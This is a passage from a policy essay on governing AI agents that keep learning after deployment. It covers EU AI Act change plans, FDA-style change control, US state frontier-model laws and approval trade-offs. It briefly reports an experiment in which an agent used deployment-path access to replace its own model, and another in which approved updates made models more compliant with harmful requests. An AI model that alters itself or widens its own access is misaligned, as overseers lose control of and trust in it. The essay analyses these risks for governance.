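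Two hypothetical hiring assistants can serve as test cases for these rules. Both rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. The first has a frozen model and adds lessons from managers' comments to a memory file every day. The second has no memory, but its developer updates its weights every five hours.

The rules cover the memory file because they apply to the whole AI system, not just the model. Suppose the provider's plan allows the assistant to store new names for job skills. The plan would cover an entry recording that two software certificates are equivalent, but not one recording that managers prefer graduates of a particular university. The second entry could also affect compliance by disadvantaging some groups. The distinction is easy to state, but a person or a program has to apply it to each entry.

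A plan for the assistant with changing weights has to set limits on results, because nobody can read the changes. It might require the gap in selection rates between men and women with equivalent applications to stay below two percentage points. Measuring that gap is slow because, by the usual statistical standards, distinguishing selection rates of 20 and 22 percent takes about 6,500 applications from each group. Testing 34 versions a week would take about 440,000 applications. Using pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name would reduce the number, but the developer would still have to test continuously.

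A provider can reduce this burden by writing a broad plan. CERRE notes that the breadth of the first assessment is a strategic choice, since it determines who has to reassess what later. But if the plan covers almost anything the assistant might learn, almost no change will require a new assessment. CERRE wants regulators to publish criteria, a list of the kinds of change that matter, and examples of changes that do and do not require reassessment. It adds that a new assessment need not repeat tests of things the change did not affect.

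Some of CERRE's examples show gaps that would remain. In one, a hospital uses a risk-scoring system whose output feeds an anaesthesia adviser and a ward alarm. The scoring system's provider releases an improved version that fits its change plan. The new scores have a different distribution, so the other two systems may perform worse even though nobody has changed them. A learning agent that supplies information to other agents could cause the same problem every day.

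In another example, a company gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant, and the personnel department starts using it to compare candidates. There is no assessed purpose to check this new use against, and it is unclear when the use becomes high-risk. An assistant that learns from the department's habits could gradually go from summarising applications to ranking them without anyone deciding that it should. CERRE considers the Act poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

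Article 15 of the Act also requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs shape the data it later learns from. Either hiring assistant could create such a loop, because managers can rate only the people they hire. If an assistant wrongly rejects applicants who have taken a career break, it will never receive evidence that they would have done well. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it, but does not specify what the system should learn from the interruption.

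None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The deadline for uses such as hiring moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. High-risk systems in regulated products have until August 2, 2028, according to another firm, Barnes & Thornburg. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement. Companies that build learning agents in 2026 therefore have time to write change plans, but no settled standard for what a good plan contains.

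For general-purpose models, it is hard to decide when a modified model has become a new one. Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest that an outside company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. No memory file would reach that threshold, and neither would a typical five-hour update. The EU's Joint Research Centre has explored measuring the change in behaviour directly, by comparing a model's abilities or its individual answers before and after modification. Such a comparison could detect learning stored in either the agent's memory or its weights, provided that testers load both.

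### Change plans for medical devices

American medical regulation offers a model for planning changes in advance. Since December 2022, federal law has let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application each time. The FDA's guidance divides a plan into three parts:

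- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results they must achieve;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

For example, a company that sells software for reading chest scans might plan to retrain it on images from additional scanners. The protocol would specify the test images, the minimum accuracy and what happens if a new version misses that minimum. The plan would not cover adding the ability to diagnose another disease.

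The guidance recommends a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify. The first hiring assistant would fit this model if its memory had fixed fields, such as equivalent job titles, but not if it could store lessons of any kind. A plan for the second could allow repeated retraining towards one measurable goal. The guidance covers automatic updates, but updating every five hours makes the test's accuracy much more important. Suppose one update in ten is harmful and the test misses 5 percent of harmful updates. A company that releases one update a year then has a 0.5 percent chance of releasing a harmful one that year. With 34 updates a week, the chance of releasing at least one harmful update is about 16 percent every week.

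The medical model also benefits from stable goals. Doctors can often establish later whether a scan showed a tumour, but nobody can write an equally firm test for whether an assistant has become slightly too eager to please.

### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model of this size or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

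A customer's growing memory file would probably trigger none of this, because the frontier model stays the same. A five-hour update might not either. The developer sets its own criterion, so hundreds of small changes could go unreported unless the developer compares each version with the last one it reported on.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. A loop that releases a version every five hours would produce 14 more versions within New York's reporting window and 72 within California's. Incident reports can help regulators learn from a failure, but they don't give anyone the power to approve or refuse the update that causes it.

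Wilf-Townsend thinks laws that classify models by training computation will fit learning systems badly. Training computation is a proxy for a model's ability at release, so it becomes less informative if the model gains abilities in use. If every user's copy develops separately, there are also at least as many models as users, which he suggests could finally make regulating by model unworkable. Regulating companies instead would help only partly, because many important changes would happen after a company finishes building its model.

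### Governing what surrounds the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue in *Comprehensive AI Governance Requires Addressing Non-Model Capability Gains* that rules for models should stay but need others alongside them. Their concern is that an AI system can gain abilities without an advance in its base model, by spending more computation on each answer, using better tools and instructions, or getting access to restricted data. Big Sleep, for example, added a code browser and a debugger to a language model and found a previously unknown software vulnerability.

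Goemans and colleagues treat continual learning as another source of such gains, one that may become prominent later. They say it typically involves changing weights. The assistant with the memory file keeps the same weights, so on that definition it would count as a model with better surroundings. Who can control the change matters more than the label. For systems that add a lot to a model's abilities, Goemans and colleagues want the company that builds the system to share responsibility for testing it. For models that keep learning, they suggest monitoring after release to detect drift.

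They also consider rules for the other parties involved:

- Companies could need internal committees, reporting channels and, in the strictest version, official authorisation.
- Agents could have identifiers, limits on what they can access, and rules for communicating with one another.
- Cloud providers could watch for suspicious patterns of use, although privacy law and cost may make this impractical.

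The paper acknowledges that each approach has weaknesses. Company rules can turn into box-ticking, favour established firms, and miss openly available models that anyone can modify. A critic could also argue that the base model remains the best place to intervene because it still limits what any surrounding system can achieve. Goemans and colleagues reply that as ordinary models improve, more people can reach dangerous abilities by adding to them, even if the most advanced models still set the upper limit.

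Of these proposals, limiting access would have made the clearest difference in Irregular's experiment. The agent could not have replaced its own model without access to the deployment path, regardless of how the model was trained or what committees the company had.

### Delay, privacy and lost corrections

The argument for requiring human approval is that a bad update can affect many requests before anyone notices. If an agent handles a million requests a day and an unreviewed update makes one in 1,000 fail, it causes 1,000 failures a day. A review that catches the fault before release prevents 7,000 failures for each week it would have gone unnoticed.

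A week-long review delays good updates as well as harmful ones. If an agent that handles a million requests a day fails on one in 10,000, and the developer has a correction ready, waiting a week allows 700 more failures. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how often updates cause harm, how much harm they cause, and how many harmful updates the review catches. Approval also doesn't guarantee that an update is safe. In Intel's Enmo experiment, two changes passed the gate, and the models then complied with more harmful requests.

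Human review of individual memories would also take a lot of labor. If 10,000 people each have an assistant that stores five entries a day, and each entry takes 20 seconds to review, the work would take about 278 hours a day, or 35 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. They would be reading notes about strangers' health, money and families. Wilf-Townsend likewise warns that continuous monitoring of individual copies could raise privacy concerns. He proposes instead to regulate how developers allow their models to change. An FDA-style plan does this by letting people approve a type of change without reading everyone's files.

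Strict approval requirements can also block corrections that should take effect immediately. If a user tells an assistant about a peanut allergy, the next shopping list needs to reflect it. The user is the right person to approve that entry and can check it without technical knowledge. But the user can't sensibly approve a weight update that affects millions of others, or a rule that lets the assistant send other people's details to third parties.

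Authority to approve a change should depend on who the change can affect and whether it loosens a restriction. Users could add and delete facts about themselves. A deploying firm could approve lessons that affect only its own staff and customers, within limits set by the developer. The developer would have to approve changes to shared weights, permissions or the update rule, and would be accountable for them. An agent could propose any of these changes but could not approve any that gave it more access or weakened its supervision.

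Restoring a tested version should usually need less approval than releasing an untested one, because people may have to act within minutes. But the agent should not be able to restore a version itself, since that version might lack a later safety correction. A person restoring the hiring assistant's old weights would need to check for this too, in case they bring back a bias the developer had since removed.
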